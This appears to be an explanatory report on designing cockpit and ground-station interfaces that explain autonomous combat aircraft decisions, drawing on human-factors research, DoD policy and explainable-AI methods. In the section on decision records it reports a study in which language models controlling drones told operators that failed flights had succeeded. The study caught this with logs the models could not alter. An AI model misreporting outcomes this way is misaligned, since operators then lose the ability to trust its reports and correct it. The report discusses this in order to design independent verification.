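# Designing Interfaces That Explain Autonomous Aircraft Decisions to Military Operators

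## What the operator of an autonomous aircraft has to understand

An autonomous aircraft's software chooses some of its actions in flight, such as its route or the target it tracks, without a person commanding each one. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed jets of this kind, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), to fly and fight beside crewed fighters. A human operator, often called a "warfighter" in US military sources, still directs them and may be the pilot of a nearby fighter, a controller on the ground or a commander. The operator also remains responsible for the result, since the US Defense Department's principles for AI hold humans responsible for the use and outcomes of such systems (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, *Trusted Partners*, 2021). The interface's displays, messages and records therefore need to let the operator follow what the aircraft decided and why.

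Pilots know why they turned their own aircraft, but when they direct an autonomous one, they set a task and see a result. The reasons for what it did in between are stored in its computer as sensor readings and calculated scores. Human wingmen also use their own judgement, but they are easier to understand than software because they trained with the pilot and can answer a question over the radio in a few words. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies review of the research for the US military, warned that people and AI systems gather information through different sensors and probably interpret it through quite different models, so they have many chances to form conflicting pictures of the same situation.

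Speed adds to the difficulty. The committee describes the human as "on the loop" when software acts faster than anyone can follow or handles more data than anyone can read. Nobody then expects the operator to catch an error before it happens. The operator may still be able to switch the automation off or change its later behavior, but needs to know what it has been doing to judge when to do so.

### Control from the cockpit in late 2026

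In early October 2026 the pilot of an F-22 fighter directed a CCA, Anduril's YFQ-44A, in flight for the first time. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) quotes the Air Force as saying that the pilot was "issuing high-level tactical directives to a single YFQ-44A". The drone's own software turned those directives into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the Air Force compared the pilot to a quarterback in American football. The comparison is apt in one respect, since a quarterback calls the plays but does not choose each teammate's every step.

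That flight involved one drone. In November, several CCAs flew in formation under Hivemind, Shield AI's autonomy software, and carried out tactics against aircraft too distant to see, according to Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*. The operator of such a group has to follow how the aircraft act together as well as what each one does.

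Pilots have so far given their orders mostly through touchscreen tablets. In a demonstration in spring 2026, an F-35 pilot used a tablet called Bashi to direct an MQ-20 Avenger, an older uncrewed jet that stood in for a CCA. According to GA-ASI (2026), the MQ-20's maker, the pilot could order tactical manoeuvres and move waypoints, and the drone sent back tracks of other aircraft based on the positions they broadcast. Autonodyne, which makes the tablet, says the flight lasted three and a half hours.

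The test showed that the link and the tablet worked, but the F-35 stayed on the ground throughout, and a pilot in a parked aircraft can give a tablet far more attention than one who is flying and fighting. Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-35, says its own testing has shown that a tablet is workable for controlling several drones at once, according to TWZ's *F-35 AI-Enabled Drone Controller Capability Successfully Demonstrated*. But the operator needs more than a way to send orders. In a February test with an F-22, the MQ-20 took orders to patrol and to engage airborne threats, and GA-ASI said its autonomy also used onboard sensors to "make independent decisions". The pilot needs an explanation of those decisions because he or she did not make them.

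### The decision chain: Wingman 2 leaves its route

The following example is invented, as are all its figures. A pilot in a crewed fighter leads two uncrewed escorts, Wingman 1 and Wingman 2, along a briefed route, meaning the one that everybody agreed on before take-off. The briefing mentioned no missile sites near this part of it. Over eleven seconds, this happens aboard Wingman 2:

| Time | Link in the chain | Event |
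|---|---|---|
| 14:07:21 | What it sensed | The radar receiver picks up a signal from the ground ahead. |
| 14:07:26 | What it concluded | The software classifies the signal as the radar of a surface-to-air missile site, with 82% confidence. |
| 14:07:30 | Which options it weighed | The software compares staying on the route, circling short of the area to collect more data, and flying around it at a cost of four minutes and 6% of the aircraft's fuel. |
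| 14:07:32 | What it did | Wingman 2 leaves the briefed route and begins the detour. |

A decision chain is the series of steps from what the aircraft sensed, to what it concluded, to which options it weighed, to what it did. Unless the pilot's map is designed to show more, it displays only the last step, as a symbol drifting away from its planned line.

Wingman 2 could drift because, for example, its navigation system has failed, an enemy is jamming it, another controller has sent it an order, or it has found a threat. Each cause calls for a different response. If there is a missile site ahead, the pilot has to consider the fighter's route and Wingman 1's before dealing with the missing escort. If Wingman 2 is reacting to a signal from a harmless air-traffic radar, the pilot may want it back at once.

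Any step in the chain can also fail. The receiver could locate the signal in the wrong place, the classifier could misidentify the type of radar, or the planner could leave out a shorter detour. Two errors might even cancel out and produce a sensible turn for a bad reason. A pilot who saw only the turn would consider it a success, and would be poorly prepared the next time the same error caused a bad turn.

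### Situation awareness and mental models

Researchers who study pilots call this kind of knowledge situation awareness. The National Academies committee adopts the standard definition from Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies human performance. The definition has three levels: perception (noticing what is there), comprehension (understanding what it means) and projection (predicting what will happen to it soon).

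In the example, perception means noticing that Wingman 2 has left its line. Comprehension means understanding that it is avoiding a suspected missile site and that the fighter has lost part of its escort. Projection means working out that the drone will rejoin four minutes late, with 6% less fuel than the plan allowed, and judging whether it can still finish the mission. A display that shows only position supports perception quite well, but the pilot has to guess the rest.

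The committee cites a 2021 review in which Endsley found 47 studies, some from military aviation, where situation awareness predicted how well people performed. Situation awareness differs from good performance, since someone can understand a situation perfectly and still choose badly, or do well by luck without understanding it.

Uncertainty also enters at each level, and the 82% in the example covers only part of it. Endsley and Debra Jones, whose scheme the National Academies committee describes, separate uncertainty about the raw data, what the data mean, what will happen next and whether the chosen action will work. Wingman 2's figure applies to what the signal means. It doesn't cover whether the detour is safe or whether the receiver has located the site correctly, so a pilot who reads "82%" as the chance that the decision is right has misunderstood it.

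People fail to build a full picture mostly because of their own mental limits. In *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), Endsley identified attention and working memory as the critical limits and argued that mental models play a large part in getting around them. A mental model is the operator's working picture of how the autonomous system behaves and why. It builds up over training and many flights, whereas situation awareness changes from second to second.

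A pilot who has learned that Wingman 2 goes around suspected missile sites whenever it has the fuel can understand the turn at 14:07:32 almost at a glance, while one who believes that it leaves its route only on command will mistake the turn for a malfunction. An accurate mental model therefore reduces how much the display has to explain. The National Academies committee expected accurate models to become harder to maintain as AI systems learn and change their behaviour, and a software update between two missions could also make a pilot's model outdated.

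### Trust, reliance and calibration

No pilot will understand everything the software does, so pilots rely partly on trust. In *Trust in Automation*, a review that later research relies on heavily, Lee and See (2004) argued that trust guides how people use automation when its complexity or an unforeseen situation makes complete understanding impractical.

Trust here means the operator's willingness to depend on the system, and researchers usually measure it by asking for ratings. Konaev and colleagues define it as a belief, namely confidence that the system's conclusions are reliable and that it can do its job. Reliance is what the operator does with the system's choice, which may be to accept, check or override it. Trust and reliance often differ. A pilot under attack may accept a detour that seems doubtful because there is no time to check it. Rules may also require a pilot to check every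 turn, even one who trusts the drone completely. Lee and See note that reliance comes in degrees, though much of the research treats it as all or nothing.

Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. Suppose Wingman 2's classifier does well over open country but often errs near cities, where many civilian radars operate. A pilot with calibrated trust would accept a detour over open country but check the same detour more closely beside an airport. An overtrusting pilot would accept both and lose an escort for four minutes because of an air-traffic radar. An undertrusting pilot would order the drone back onto its route in both places, which could take it into range of a real missile. Lee and See call these failures misuse (relying on automation where it is unreliable) and disuse (rejecting automation that is capable). *The more you know*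 (Kraus et al., 2019) explains that distrustful drivers keep hold of the wheel when the automation would drive more safely, while overtrusting drivers put themselves and others at risk.

Higher trust therefore doesn't prove that an interface is better. A display that makes pilots trust Wingman 2 more everywhere helps over open country, if they trusted it too little there, but does harm near the city. The National Academies committee observes that trust also directly influences how people divide their attention. A pilot who trusts the drone too much will probably look at it less often and be slower to see that it has turned.

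### Transparency and explanation

Transparency is the extent to which an interface shows the system's state, reasons and expected outcomes. An explanation is a message or display that says why the system made a particular decision. The terms overlap, and writers use them inconsistently. The National Academies committee distinguishes them mainly by time. A transparent display helps the operator understand in real time what the system is doing, while explainability concerns, in retrospect, the logic and factors behind an action or recommendation. Slides from a National Academies workshop add that transparency is built into the operator's normal display, while explanations are often separate from it.

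For Wingman 2, a map showing the new route, the suspected missile site and the new rejoining time would count as transparency, while a line of text reading "Left route to avoid suspected missile site, 82% confidence" would count as an explanation. The boundary is not sharp, because the mark on the map already shows most of the reason, and one widely used model of transparency, whose three levels are much like Endsley's, includes reasoning as a level. The distinction is still useful because a pilot can take in a mark on a map at a glance but has to stop and read a sentence.

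### Reasons compete for attention

On 1 December 2026 Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, told a military simulation conference that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected". Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports that Cropsey said the mental load was already "overwhelming" operators in real time and asked for something closer to a phone, which is complex inside and simple to use. The aim is reasonable, but operators, unlike most phone users, need to know why the machine did something and are held responsible for its choices.

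Having to direct several aircraft makes the problem worse. The Air Force has not decided how many CCAs one person will direct, and Trevithick notes that past proposals range from three to eight per crewed fighter. If, hypothetically, each drone makes one decision worth explaining every two minutes, and each explanation takes five seconds to read, reading them takes an eighth of the pilot's time with three drones and a third with eight. The pilot also has to fly the fighter, watch for enemies and talk to other people.

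The interface cannot leave the reasons out either, because the pilot at 14:07:32 may be flying toward the same missile site. But people generally cannot absorb extensive explanations when their workload is high, according to the National Academies committee, which would mostly provide them before a decision or after the mission. Experiments disagree on how much workload the extra information adds. The committee also cites studies in which explanations led people to rely too much on automation, even when the explanations told them nothing new. The pilot needs enough of the decision chain to act on, presented when there is attention to spare and in a form that makes a bad decision easy to recognize.

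Experiments can test whether a particular display manages this, and most of them report two kinds of statistics. A p value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the display had no effect, so p = 0.03 means that chance alone would produce such a difference about three times in a hundred. Eta squared (η²) is the share of the variation in people's scores that is associated with what the experimenters changed, and by a common rule of thumb 0.01 is small, 0.06 is medium and 0.14 is large. Partial eta squared is calculated the same way after setting aside the variation due to other factors in the experiment.

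## Working out what the operator needs to know

Before drawing any screen, a designer needs a list of information requirements, the things an operator has to know to make each decision in the job. For the invented flight of Wingman 2, one requirement might be that the pilot can tell within five seconds of the turn whether its cause endangers the fighter. A map symbol, a spoken message or a line of text could each meet that requirement. A team that starts with the screen will probably show whatever data the aircraft already transmits, such as fault codes, which are easier to obtain than the reason for a turn.

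### Interviews and task analysis

Designers usually begin with the people who do the job. In goal-directed task analysis, which Endsley developed, the analyst asks experienced operators about their goals, then the decisions each goal involves, and finally what they must perceive, understand and predict to make each decision. One goal of the pilot leading the two escorts is to get past the enemy's air defences, which involves deciding whether to keep to the briefed route. To decide, the pilot needs to know where the suspected missile site is, whether its missiles can reach the route and when the formation would come within range. The analyst asks what pilots would ideally know without discussing current displays, since pilots may otherwise just ask for better versions of them.

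Experts often leave out what they do by habit, so analysts also ask about particular events. In the critical decision method, which the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues developed in the 1980s, an expert recounts one difficult incident several times. The first account establishes the order of events. Later ones add what the expert noticed, expected and considered doing at each point, and what a novice would have missed. A designer working on Wingman 2 could ask pilots about a time when a human wingman left the formation without warning.

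Hardly any pilots have directed an uncrewed jet, though, so these interviews mostly collect experience with human wingmen. Pilots may take it for granted that a wingman will call on the radio before turning away, but software does that only if somebody designs it to. Even crude simulator sessions help if the analyst stops them at awkward moments and asks what the pilot wants to know. A task analysis still covers only the tasks somebody thought of, so if nobody imagined an escort leaving its route on its own, the list will contain nothing for that case.

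### Work domain analysis and the German cockpit concept

Work domain analysis reduces this problem by describing the system the operator controls and its limits, without assuming a particular sequence of tasks. For example, fuel and weapon range constrain a mission whatever happens in it. The main tool is the abstraction hierarchy, which the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen devised. It describes a system at five levels, from its purpose down to its physical equipment. An operator can read up from an item to see why it matters, or down to see how the system achieves it. Wingman 2's fuel pump matters because it feeds the engine, which the drone needs to keep up with the fighter it protects. An operator can follow these links to work out the consequences of an event that nobody planned for.

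Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich (2026), at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), used the method in *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* to design a display for managing several drones from a fighter cockpit. In their concept, planning software gathers information and proposes plans for all the aircraft. The pilot sets objectives and priorities, monitors progress and chooses between plans when the software cannot identify a single best one. Ernst and colleagues compare the task with Google Maps, which offers a few routes and lists the time, distance and fuel efficiency of each. A combat plan has too many properties to list without cluttering the screen, so they worked with military pilots to sort the properties into levels. The right-hand column below applies those levels to the invented example.

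| Level | In the DLR concept | For Wingman 2's detour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expected success of the whole mission | Whether the mission can still succeed with one escort away |
| 2 | Compliance with objectives; level of risk | Escort task interrupted; less risk to the drone, perhaps more to the fighter |
| 3 | Tasking, timing and use of resources; risks to the pilot's aircraft, the drones and friendly forces, and of mishaps | Four minutes late, 6% of fuel spent, one escort left beside the fighter |
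| 4 | Physical functions, such as flight and weapon performance | Range and speed available after the detour |
| 5 | Physical elements, such as engine and hydraulics status | Fuel in the tanks, condition of the radar receiver |

The top three levels stay on the screen, and the pilot can open the lower two by clicking an icon. This is a compromise between ecological interface design, which keeps every level visible, and the "dark display" approach, which shows only departures from normal.

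The hierarchy also shows that a summary figure can hide differences between plans. In one sample plan, compliance with objectives is 60%, risk is 80% and overall success is 40%. Ernst and colleagues describe the top figure as the sum of the two below it and give no formula, but averaging 60% compliance with 20% risk avoided would give 40%. If that is the calculation, a plan with 80% compliance and 100% risk would also score 40%, although most pilots would consider the two plans very different. The score would also not be the probability that the mission succeeds. Both are good reasons to keep the second-level figures visible.

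Another of their examples closely resembles Wingman 2's situation. Eight drones are about to strike an airfield when a surface-to-air missile system appears near the runway. The software proposes two new plans, and the display shows them beside the failing one so that the pilot can compare objectives, risks and timings before choosing. Wingman 2, however, turned without asking, eleven seconds after it first picked up the signal, so its pilot needs to understand a choice the software has already made.

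The published levels are incomplete for that purpose. They describe the mission and the aircraft, and would show a missile site as higher risk to the drones. A designer using them alone could easily omit how the software identified the site and how certain that identification was. The concept is also untested with fighter pilots, though several helped to develop it. In earlier simulator studies, airline and drone pilots using displays of this type identified abnormal conditions accurately and rated the displays as clear. Ernst and colleagues adapted the approach from earlier DLR work on monitoring the state of a drone's systems, which is simpler than judging a mission plan.

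### The SAT model

The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model deals directly with the machine's reasoning. An "agent" here is a robot or program that chooses its own actions. Chen, Procci and colleagues proposed the model at the US Army Research Laboratory in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). They drew on Endsley's three levels and on a framework that describes software agents by their beliefs, desires and intentions. They also used Lee's proposal that operators should be able to see a system's purpose, process and performance, and the history of each.

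Level 1 of the model covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. Level 2 covers the agent's reasoning, including the constraints and opportunities it considered. Level 3 covers the agent's predictions, including the likely consequences, the chance of success and the uncertainty in those predictions.

A later paper from the same line of research, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), gives a practical reason for including level 2. Suppose an agent plans around three constraints, and the operator knows from an intelligence report that one of them no longer matters. The operator can tell the agent to ignore that constraint if the interface shows it, but may never realize that a better plan exists if the interface shows only the agent's plan. Similarly, a pilot who knew that friendly forces had destroyed the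 missile site that morning could order Wingman 2 back, but only after learning that it had turned because of the site.

Unlike Endsley's levels, which build on one another, the levels of SAT are independent. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome (levels 1 and 3). Wingman 2's message would then be something like "Detouring, four minutes late", which omits the missile site the pilot may be flying towards.

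A designer could avoid the omission by treating the site as something the drone has perceived and putting it in level 1. The 2018 paper describes a display that did this for a robot "mule" carrying supplies for infantry. Its level 1 version showed the robot's perception of its surroundings and of its human teammates' activities, and even the strongest current influence on its reasoning. Level 2 added the main reason for its actions, such as saving time. The line between state and reason is evidently a matter of judgement, so two teams could both follow SAT and build different displays.

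Uncertainty is similarly hard to assign to one level. Both papers put it in level 3 because predictions depend on things that nobody knows exactly. But the robot's display showed uncertainty as a halo around the icons for what the robot had perceived, which belong to level 1, and Wingman 2's 82% is also about the present. It seems safer to ask about uncertainty for every item on the list than only for predictions.

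### Lyons's models

Chen and colleagues also built on work by Joseph Lyons, a psychologist at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. In 2013 Lyons proposed four models that a robot should convey to the people working with it. The intentional model covers what the robot is for and how it is meant to behave towards people. The task model covers its current goal, progress, abilities and errors. The analytical model covers the principles it uses to make decisions, and the environment model covers what it has detected about its surroundings, such as terrain, weather or threats. Lyons added two models about the people. One covers how they and the robot divide the work, and the other covers what the robot has detected about a person's state, such as stress or overload.

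The two schemes overlap a good deal. Wingman 2's new route belongs to SAT level 1 and Lyons's task model, and its comparison of three options belongs to SAT level 2 and Lyons's analytical model. SAT is more useful for a single decision because it makes the designer consider what the machine predicts will happen next, and Lyons's scheme has no separate model for that.

Lyons's scheme covers more of the facts that stay the same from flight to flight than SAT does. For example, its account of intent includes whether Wingman 2 puts its own survival before protecting the fighter. A pilot who is wrong about this will misread many of its turns. Such facts seldom change in flight, so training can convey most of them. Lyons's scheme also clearly covers the division of work, for which the original SAT model has no level. The 2018 paper extends SAT to two-way communication, which brings it closer to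 Lyons's scheme.

Neither scheme specifies which item should come first, when it should appear or how many the operator can absorb. Chen and colleagues expect workload to rise as a display shows more, and suggest that the machine do some of the work, such as calculating the chance of success. Experiments that add SAT levels one at a time give some guidance on how much to show. For priority and timing, the designer has to go back to the task analysis and ask which decision each item could change and how soon the pilot has to make that decision.

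### The requirements for Wingman 2

| Pilot's question | Information needed | SAT level |
|---|---|---|
| What is it doing? | It left the briefed route at 14:07:32 and is following a new one | 1 |
| What has it detected, and where? | A radar signal from the ground ahead, with an estimated position | 1 |
| Why did it turn? | It classified the signal as a missile site's radar, and it avoids such sites when it has the fuel | 2 |
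| What else did it consider? | Staying on the route, or circling short of the area to collect more data | 2 |
| What will the detour cost? | Four minutes and 6% of its fuel, with the time and place of rejoining | 3 |
| How sure is it? | 82% for the type of radar; separate estimates for the site's position and the safety of the detour | All three |
| Can I still call it back? | Whether it will accept the order, and the last moment at which returning makes sense | None |

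The last row came from thinking about what the pilot might do next. Chen and colleagues cite research that describes a transparent system partly by what operators can do with it, such as correcting its assumptions or comparing solutions in a "what if" mode. A pilot who fully understands the turn still needs to know whether Wingman 2 will obey a recall.

The second and third rows have the highest priority because the pilot's own safety may depend on them. The options the software rejected can probably wait until after the flight, unless the pilot is thinking of overruling the software.

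### Pilot, controller and commander

The table would look different for another operator. The pilot has only seconds to spare and may be within range of the same missiles. A ground controller is not flying and can look at more of the evidence, such as the direction of the signal, the classifier's second-best guess and whether another aircraft picked up the same radar. If the controller has other aircraft heading for the area, the site's position matters more than Wingman 2's fuel.

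A commander responsible for several formations rarely needs to hear about a single turn. The commander needs to know whether the mission will be late, whether the site changes the plan for aircraft that have not yet taken off, and whether the drones are staying within the commander's risk limits. Combined reports can mislead. If five drones avoid the same valley, the commander has to know whether all five detected a radar or whether one did and relayed the detection to the rest.

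Operators also need to know about each other's orders. If the controller has already ordered Wingman 2 back, the pilot must see that order, or the aircraft's next turn will puzzle the pilot as much as the first did. Ernst and colleagues suggest their design could also serve ground stations and larger command aircraft. But they developed it with fighter pilots, so a team using it elsewhere should repeat the interviews with the people who work there.

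### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Some requirements come from policy. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets three for the human-machine interface of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by clearly showing which actions they have to perform and which the system will perform. It must also give "transparent feedback on system status" and provide clear procedures for switching system functions on and off.

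In SAT terms, these requirements are mostly level 1, because the interface paragraph doesn't require reasons or predictions. The word "explainable" appears in a separate paragraph of the directive, which says the relevant staff must be able to inspect, audit and explain a system's technology and data. Since the staff do the explaining, an engineer with a technical file might satisfy the wording even if the pilot sees no reasons in flight.

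The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, so it would not apply to Wingman 2 if the drone carried only sensors and jammers. Even for an armed drone, the interface paragraph covers decisions about engaging targets, and a detour is not obviously one of those. Under the directive's training requirements, the military services must make sure that operators and commanders understand what a system's autonomy can and cannot do under realistic conditions, according to AGORA's unofficial copy, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*.

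This version of the directive took effect on 25 January 2023 and is the latest confirmed one. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still referred to the update as pending in late July. The deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new text.

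The changes could weaken the directive's safeguards or widen its scope. Senator Ruben Gallego warned that weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and civilian harm, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, which might bring route-planning software within its scope. A design team can treat the 2023 wording as a minimum for now, but should check the Pentagon's directives website before putting it into a contract.

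## Recording decisions so that the explanation is true

An interface can show only what the aircraft recorded or what someone can work out from the recording. If Wingman 2 stores its position and heading but discards the classifier's 82%, the interface can't display that figure later, and any explanation of the turn becomes a guess. The software therefore has to save the data behind each item on the list of information requirements as it decides.

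Ordinary flight recorders save little of this. On a modern aircraft they can store more than 1,000 parameters, including autopilot settings and the positions of the control surfaces, but investigators have to get the reasons for a turn from the pilot or the cockpit voice recording. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) proposed that a robot's recorder should also keep the high-level decisions of its AI. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. The draft includes a field for the robot's decision and the reason for it, but the field is optional, so a robot that saved little more than the time and a checksum would comply. A standard for combat aircraft should require the recorder to save the reason for each decision.

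### The decision record

A usable decision record needs ten fields.

| Field | Why the record needs it |
|---|---|
| Time | Puts events aboard several aircraft in order |
| Sensor inputs | Let an engineer rerun the decision later |
| Conclusion and confidence | Show what the software took the signal to be, and how sure it was |
| Options considered | Show what it rejected |
| Rule or constraint applied | Gives the reason for the choice |
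| Option chosen | Links the reason to the action |
| Command issued | Helps to locate a fault between the decision and the flight controls |
| Outcome | Shows what the aircraft actually did |
| Software version | Another version might decide differently on the same inputs |
| Operator inputs | Separate the software's own decisions from those that a person ordered |

The command and the outcome need separate fields because a command can fail. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026), language models commanded drones, mostly in simulation. The models told the operator that 62 of the 124 failed flights had succeeded. In 23 of those 62, the model had received a true message that looked like a report of completion, most often the word "success" for a movement the drone had accepted but not yet made. The researchers could catch these errors because they scored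 each flight from telemetry and logs that the model could not alter. The outcome field should likewise come from the navigation sensors and never from the software that made the decision.

Winfield and colleagues also require data to flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording cannot affect the robot's behaviour. They point out that a robot answering "Why did you just do that?" would have to read its own recorder, which would break this rule. On an aircraft, a separate display computer could read a copy of the recorded data.

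Here is the record for Wingman 2, with invented details like the rest of the example. Every entry would also include the software version and the latest operator input, though there was no operator input in this case.

| Time | Fields | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14:07:21 | Sensor inputs | Radar signal from the ground ahead; position accurate to 3 km |
| 14:07:26 | Conclusion and confidence | Missile-site radar 82%, air-traffic radar 11%, other 7% |
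| 14:07:30 | Options; rules applied | Stay on route: enters missile range, which the rules forbid at 70% confidence or more. Circle short: eight minutes late, over the five-minute limit. Fly around: four minutes and 6% of fuel, within limits |
| 14:07:32 | Option chosen; command | Fly around; new waypoints sent to the autopilot |
| 14:21:40 | Outcome | Back on the briefed route, four minutes late, with 6% of fuel spent on the detour |

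An interface can use these entries directly to fill in a message such as "Left route to avoid suspected missile site, 82% confidence", a timeline or an event log. The entries also show why the drone didn't circle and collect more data, which the message leaves out. The software should also record detours that it evaluates and rejects, since a pilot may well want to know why an escort flew straight on.

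### Faithful and plausible explanations

A faithful explanation reports the factors that produced the decision, not merely a plausible reason that fits what people can see. Suppose a thunderstorm also lay on the briefed route. "Turned to avoid the storm" would fit Wingman 2's path, but a pilot who believed it might steer the fighter around the storm and into range of the missiles.

In *User-intuitive Explanations for Increasing the Transparency of Autonomous Agents*, Stramandinoli, Israelsen and colleagues adopt a definition that requires an explanation to be an accurate proxy for the decision maker and comprehensible to people. A printout of every number in a neural network would be accurate, but people couldn't understand it. A clear but false explanation is harder to spot, because readers cannot tell from the explanation alone whether it is true. How far a designer can guarantee its truth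 depends mostly on the kind of software that made the decision.

### Rules, behaviour trees and planners

Software that follows written rules is the easiest to explain, because the rule that applied is the reason. *Enhancing Trust in Human-AI Interaction Through Explainable Decision Support Systems* (Özcan, Friedrich and colleagues at DLR, 2025) proposes such a system for planning drone swarm missions. It uses fuzzy logic, which replaces sharp thresholds with degrees of truth, so a battery at 70% might count as mostly "sufficient" and slightly "limited". The software converts its measurements into these terms, applies every relevant if-then rule and combines the results into a recommendation. Reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, then adjusts where each term begins and how much each rule counts, but it cannot rewrite the rules.

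The explanation therefore comes from the same rules as the decision. Özcan and colleagues concede that the tuning could still make the system less intuitive. If training lowered the threshold for "high risk" to a 5% chance of loss, the explanation "the risk was high" would be faithful to the system's rules but would mislead most pilots. The researchers have not yet tested the system.

Many robots use a behaviour tree, a branching structure of checks and actions that the software runs through at regular intervals. A "sequence" branch succeeds only if all its steps succeed, while a "fallback" branch tries alternatives in order until one works. A fallback branch in Wingman 2 could try staying on the route, then circling, then flying around. If the aircraft flew around, the log would show which checks ruled out the first two options.

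*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) describes a program that uses behaviour trees to answer questions of the form "Why A and not B?" The program saves snapshots of the tree and its inputs as the robot runs, builds a model of what influences what, and searches for a change that would have produced B. In the paper's example, a robot ends a memory exercise because the user's frustration level is 0.8. The program adds that the robot would have repeated the sequence if the level had been 0.7 or lower. For Wingman 2, the answer might be that it flew around the site because its confidence was 82%, and that it would have stayed on the route if its confidence had been below 70%.

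Love and colleagues tested the program on randomly generated trees by changing one input at a time. The change altered the robot's behaviour in 687 of 1,800 comparisons, and the program's explanations included the changed input in all 687. No answer took longer than 0.4 seconds. But the program gave almost four explanations per question on average, and up to 14, so a cockpit display would need a way to select among them. The program also needs an accurate description of what each action reads and affects. If that description omits a link, the explanations may never include causes that act through it.

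A behaviour tree cannot explain its inputs either. If a neural network classified the radar signal, the tree can show that 82% exceeded the threshold, but why the network produced that figure remains unknown. Most real aircraft will probably mix software types like this, so one message may contain a reason that is certain and another that is a guess.

A planner gives each option a penalty score, chooses the option with the lowest, and can report the figures that decided its choice. Suppose a different version of Wingman 2 calculates each option's score by adding the minutes of delay, the percentage of fuel used, and 100 times the chance of losing the aircraft. It assumes a 30% chance of loss if it flies past a real missile site, and no added risk if it keeps away.

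| Option | Delay | Fuel | Risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on route | 0 | 0 | 100 × 0.82 × 0.30 = 24.6 | 24.6 |
| Circle short | 8 | 9 | 0 | 17 |
| Fly around | 4 | 6 | 0 | 10 |

Flying around has the lowest penalty. If *c* is the confidence that the site is real, staying on the route has a penalty of 30*c*, which is less than 10 only when *c* is below one third. The planner can therefore truthfully report that it would have stayed on the route at any confidence under about 33%. The figures also show that the planner treats four minutes of delay as equal to a 4% chance of losing the aircraft, which a commander may want to dispute.

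### Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning

A neural network trained by reinforcement learning gives no such reason. It passes its inputs through layers of learned numbers and produces either a command or a score for each possible action. None of the steps in between is labelled "missile site" or "five-minute limit", for example, so researchers have to infer an explanation afterwards.

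One way to explain an autonomous aircraft's decision is to compare the reward for the action it took with the rewards for the alternatives. Kar, Dey and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI*. They trained a simulated fighter to choose among six actions, such as turning left, accelerating and shooting, and it completed its task in 825 of 1,000 test runs. Averaged over 1,000 runs, the comparison showed that when the fighter chose to shoot, shooting generally earned a higher reward than the alternatives. This helps engineers check the training, but it doesn't explain why the fighter accelerated at a particular moment. Kar and colleagues did not test the explanations on users.

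Reward decomposition is more specific because it splits the network's predicted reward for an action into parts, such as safety and a good firing position, so a designer can see which part favoured the action. *Towards Global Explainability of Artificial Intelligence Agent Tactics in Close Air Combat* describes using it to find the strengths and weaknesses of an air combat agent's tactics. However, the parts cover only what the designers chose to reward.

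Other methods estimate which inputs mattered. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) uses saliency maps, which rank the inputs by their influence on the action. In its maps, the distance to the target became more prominent as the aircraft approached it. For Wingman 2, a saliency map might highlight the radar receiver, but the pilot still wouldn't know whether the network had treated the signal as a missile site or as something else.

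A simpler model can also stand in for the network. Stramandinoli and colleagues describe a widely used method called LIME, which feeds slightly altered copies of one input to the network and fits a simple formula to the outputs. The formula is approximate and applies only to inputs close to the original. Partners in a European air combat project extracted a decision tree from a neural network that plans paths for several agents, according to EASN's *European Initiative for Collaborative Air Combat Standardization*. If such a tree controls the aircraft, its branches are the real reasons for the aircraft's decisions. If the network stays in control and the tree only supplies explanations, the tree's output can differ from the network's without anyone in the cockpit noticing.

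### The Southeast University system

Researchers at Southeast University in Nanjing tried to generate explanations directly from flight data. *Interpreting Decision-Making Behavior in AI-Piloted Aircraft in Aerial Combat Scenarios* (2025) describes their system, which turns five seconds of a simulated dogfight into a sentence about what the AI pilot is doing and why.

The team trained a pool of AI pilots with reinforcement learning, had pairs of them fight, and cut a random five-second segment from each fight. Each segment gives the position, speed, pitch and heading of both aircraft every tenth of a second, or twelve numbers at each of about 50 moments. An expert system, a program of hand-written rules, labelled each segment with a short sentence in a fixed format, although the paper's introduction describes the labels as manually annotated. The team then created more data by rotating and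 shifting whole trajectories, which kept the aircraft's relative positions unchanged. The team used 80% of the resulting 10,500 samples for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

The model has the same structure as a translation program. An encoder reads the segment step by step and keeps a running memory of it. A decoder then writes the sentence one word at a time, using an "attention" mechanism that gives more weight to the moments most relevant to the next word. One output describes an aircraft turning right to look for a better angle from which to attack, and another a dive to escape a pursuer.

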